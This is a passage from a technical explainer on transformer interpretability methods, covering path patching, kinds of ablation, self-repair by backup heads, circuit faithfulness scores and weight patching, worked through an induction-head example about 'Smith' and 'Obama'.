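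Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the method could isolate the other kinds of composition. For example, we could withhold the first layer's output only from the second layer's keys and let the model compute new attention patterns. If the induction head then stopped finding "Smith", that would show it depends on key composition.

### Changing one route at a time

Path patching changes the signal on one route and leaves the others alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences about John and Mary. To test the route from a head $h$ to a later component $r$, they used an original text and a changed one:

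1. Run the model on both texts and save the heads' outputs.
2. Run it on the original text with $h$'s output from the changed text. Hold every other head at its original output, and save what $r$ computes.
3. Run it on the original text once more, changing only $r$ to the saved value, and measure the change in the logits.

If $r$ is the final residual stream, the result is the head's "direct" effect on the logits, which includes routes from $h$ through MLPs because Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in the second step. If we started from the current token's embedding instead of a head, the same procedure would measure the direct path together with the other bigram paths. To isolate the direct path, we have to hold the MLPs fixed too.

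In the Barack text, the last token reaches the logits along the direct path, but it also supplies the induction head's query. We can separate these routes by changing the final "Barack" to "Jane". Let the direct path favour "Obama" by 4 logits after "Barack" and neither candidate after "Jane". Let the induction head add 5.4 to "Smith" when its query comes from "Barack" and 0.3 when it comes from "Jane", which has no earlier match. With no MLP or normalisation, the results are:

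| Token on the direct path | Token in the head's query | Lead of "Smith" over "Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | "Barack" | 5.4 − 4 = 1.4 |
| "Jane" | "Barack" | 5.4 − 0 = 5.4 |
| "Barack" | "Jane" | 0.3 − 4 = −3.7 |
| "Jane" | "Jane" | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |

Changing the last token on one route at a time raises the lead by 4.0 through the direct path and lowers it by 5.1 through the query. These large effects nearly cancel, so changing the token on both routes lowers the lead by only 1.1. To make the second row's change in a real model, we would subtract the "Barack" embedding from the final stream and add the "Jane" embedding. For the third row, we would compute the induction head's query from "Jane" and leave everything else as it was.

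Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They give each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, the final stream becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

All four copies are normally the same text. Changing the text in $x_0$ alters only the direct path, while changing it in $x_2$ alters only the path that skips the first layer and goes through the second.

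They used this to test the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. They kept the routes in that account and replaced all the induction heads' other inputs with inputs from other text. The score was 100% if the loss stayed the same at every token, and 0% if the result was as far off as when they replaced all the induction heads' inputs.

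| Input to the induction heads | Standard route only | Routes through all first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Query, from the current token | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Value, from the token to be copied | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Key, from the token before it | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

In the second column, the query and value can come from first-layer heads that attend to their own position, as well as directly from the embedding. The large improvement suggests that induction heads read a token both directly and through the first layer. Matching up to three tokens of context raised the combined score to 55.2%. The score reached 73.5% when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also accounted for one head's tendency to copy words that often repeat, regardless of what came before them.

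The low initial score shows that the simplest version of the account leaves out much of what these heads do on ordinary text. It doesn't refute the account, because the score is strict and covers everything the heads do on such text.

A high score would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is set by a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them would get a perfect score, even though the other components are also part of the vote.

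### What to put in place of an output

To remove a component's output, we have to put something in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resampling uses its output from another text. Gibson and colleagues used averages to trace single connections in their Markov-chain model.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can all give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use. Suppose a head always writes either $(5, 1)$ or $(5, -1)$, so that only the second number carries information. Zero ablation removes the constant 5 along with that information, and later layers may rely on the 5. Mean ablation might write $(5, 0)$, which the head never does. Resampling writes one of the two real outputs, but the rest of the stream still comes from the original text. An induction head could then appear to have copied "Jones"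 from a text that contains only "Smith".

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take a pair of texts with opposite right answers. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a component's activations on the two texts, and $\Delta$ its activation on the second text minus that on the first. Replacing its activation on the first text with $v$ gives a dose of

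$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta} .$$

The dose is 1 at the component's normal activation, 0 when its signal about the answer is gone, and −1 when that signal is fully reversed. If the activations are 10 and 6, then $m = 8$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation gives a dose of −4, far beyond a full reversal. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 if the average over many texts is 8, but −0.5 if it is 7. Mean ablation can therefore remove the signal in one pair of texts and partly reverse it in another.

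A more realistic replacement also tests less of what a path does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to one head's input lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing that input with the one from a prompt containing a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, and swapping one number for another can't test this because both prompts contain one.

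*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reports results for several kinds of ablation because the kind used can change which method for finding important components looks best.

### When other components make up the difference

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual heads in models of several sizes and families. Rushing and Nanda compared the direct effect lost by removing each head with the actual change in the logit. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, including some in the last layer of Pythia 1B. No attention layer or MLP comes after those last-layer heads, so the final normalisation must have compensated for them.

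In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small. The right name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57, so the backups' extra output was part of what kept the lead up.

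To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured how much removing each head changed the output, with and without the main heads. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew when the main heads were gone. A true backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

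The method has less support beyond this circuit. Its ranking agreed with the measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected explained the effects of removing induction heads better than random heads did, but they did better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five of those models.

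Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups compensate through connections that are active all the time, rather than by switching on in response to damage. Suppose a head carries a signal $s$ and adds $3s$ to the lead of "Smith", while a later component responds to the same signal by subtracting $s$. Normally $s = 1$ and the lead is 2. Removing the head makes $s$ zero, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3, because the later component's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The later component appears to repair the damage, although it follows the same rule before and after the removal.

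In one experiment, researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from normal to fully reversed, and measured how 81 other components and directions responded. The contributions of 68 of them changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the results at three signal levels predicted the results at the levels in between, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91.

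A component that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then risen, so these results favour the standing-connection account for most of the components tested. Seven of the ten testable heads in the GPT-2 name circuit also fit this account. The backups that Gong and colleagues found were already contributing 0.57 logits before the removal, so they weren't completely dormant either. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one type of question in the larger models, and they chose components whose output directions matched words for truth or falsity.

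Either way, a small drop after removing a head doesn't show that the head contributed little.

### Scoring sets of components

A set of components and connections that produces a behaviour is called a circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for methods that find circuits. They keep a circuit $C$, replace every other component's output with its value from a changed text, and measure the circuit's faithfulness:

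$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the right answer, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If the lead is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a lower score is better.

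Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these distances:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gradient estimate, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gradient estimate, changed text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
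| Consistent connections, optimised choice | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

The gradient methods estimate the effect of replacing each connection without running every experiment. The fourth method keeps connections whose estimated effects have the same sign across different samples of text. The last method tests complete routes from the embeddings to the logits, so it comes closest to measuring the paths in a path expansion. It does as well as any other method on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen.

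The evaluation uses changed texts, which favours methods that also use them. In a separate model trained to contain a known circuit, the gradient estimate with mean ablation was slightly better at identifying the right connections (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

The benchmark's other score averages faithfulness itself and is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The best method scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, so its circuits favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out heads that suppress the right name.

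These scores can also miss the direct path. If the original and changed texts both end in "to" and differ only in their names, the direct path contributes the same logits in both, so replacing it changes nothing, even if it gives "the" a much higher logit than any name. To test the direct path, we need a changed text with a different last token.

A good faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee the best circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) ran four methods on 14 tasks with 30 random seeds each, producing 1,680 circuits. It found cases where the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new examples, even when both circuits were the same size and came from the same method.

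Researchers often test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it and keeping everything else. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that what remained had low faithfulness no matter which method had selected the circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality. When both the circuit and the remainder score poorly, each probably lacks something the behaviour needs. A low score for the remainder therefore shows that the circuit contains something important, but not that it is complete.

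### Replacing weights instead of activations

An activation experiment can make a head appear responsible for information that another component computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find where training stored an ability. They copy one component's weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, keeping the text the same. Dahiya and Blondin did this kind of experiment when they transferred a trained head into an early Pythia model.

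The team first found a direction in the residual stream that represents an instruction, such as writing in capital letters. If $F$ measures how closely the stream matches that direction, the score for a component $c$ is the average over prompts of

$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})} .$$

They ran the same test with activations in place of weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while replacing weights identified MLP neurons in early layers. On the capital-letters task, removing the heads found by the activation test badly hurt performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the ability. The early neurons were also necessary, and restoring them recovered much more.

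Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons help create the instruction signal and that heads then collect and route it. To check this, they traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them. For an average head, about 35% of these neurons were among those that weight patching had found. For the best-matching head, the share averaged 54% over six tasks. This is reasonable support for their conclusion, but the heads must also depend on many other neurons.

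Replacing the weights of each neuron in turn took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. Estimating the effects with gradients took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the full test's top 1,000 in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one, so the estimate works better for choosing candidates than for making the final selection.

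Weight patching can find only abilities that differ between the two models. It is also poorly suited to the direct path, because every layer reads the embeddings, so replacing $W_E$ would change all the paths at once. We could give the final residual stream its own copy of the embedding and replace only that copy, but this would again be path patching.

### Attributing one behaviour to its paths

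We can combine these methods to explain why a model prefers "Smith" to "Obama" in the Barack text:

1. **Define the behaviour.** Measure the lead of "Smith" over "Obama" on many texts of the same form. Prepare one set of changed texts with a different last token and another with different earlier tokens, keeping the length the same. The results apply only to these candidates and these kinds of text.

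2. **Test the direct path.** Replace the "Barack" embedding with the "Jane" embedding in the final residual stream only, and recompute the last normalisation. The change in the lead is the direct path's effect relative to "Jane". Another path may still cancel it in every text, as early layers may do in models with tied embeddings.

3. **Test the other bigram paths.** Now let the MLPs at the last position read "Jane" too, while every head keeps its original output. Subtracting the effect from step 2 leaves the effect of the routes through MLPs. Repeat this with head outputs from other contexts. If the result changes, the MLPs combine the current token with the context, and there is no unique way to divide their output between the two.

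4. **Test single heads.** Change "Smith" to "Jones" near the start of the text, then copy one head's output at the last position from the changed run into the original. Measure the effect first with later layers fixed and then with them free to respond. A large effect shows that the head carries information about the name, although an earlier component may have computed it. A small effect doesn't rule the head out, because a backup may do the same work.

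5. **Test composition.** Change the opening "Barack" to "Jane", but only in the record that the induction head's key reads at "Smith". If the head stops attending to "Smith", it needs that record. To find its source, replace the output of one earlier head at a time. Two earlier heads may supply the same record, so test them together as well. Then repeat the test for the query and the value.

6. **Test the whole explanation.** Keep only the paths that the earlier steps identified and replace everything else, then do the reverse. Use at least two kinds of replacement, and remove suspected backups together with the heads they could replace. If the behaviour survives the first test and disappears in the second, the chosen paths are sufficient and at least some of them are necessary. Another set of paths could still pass both tests.
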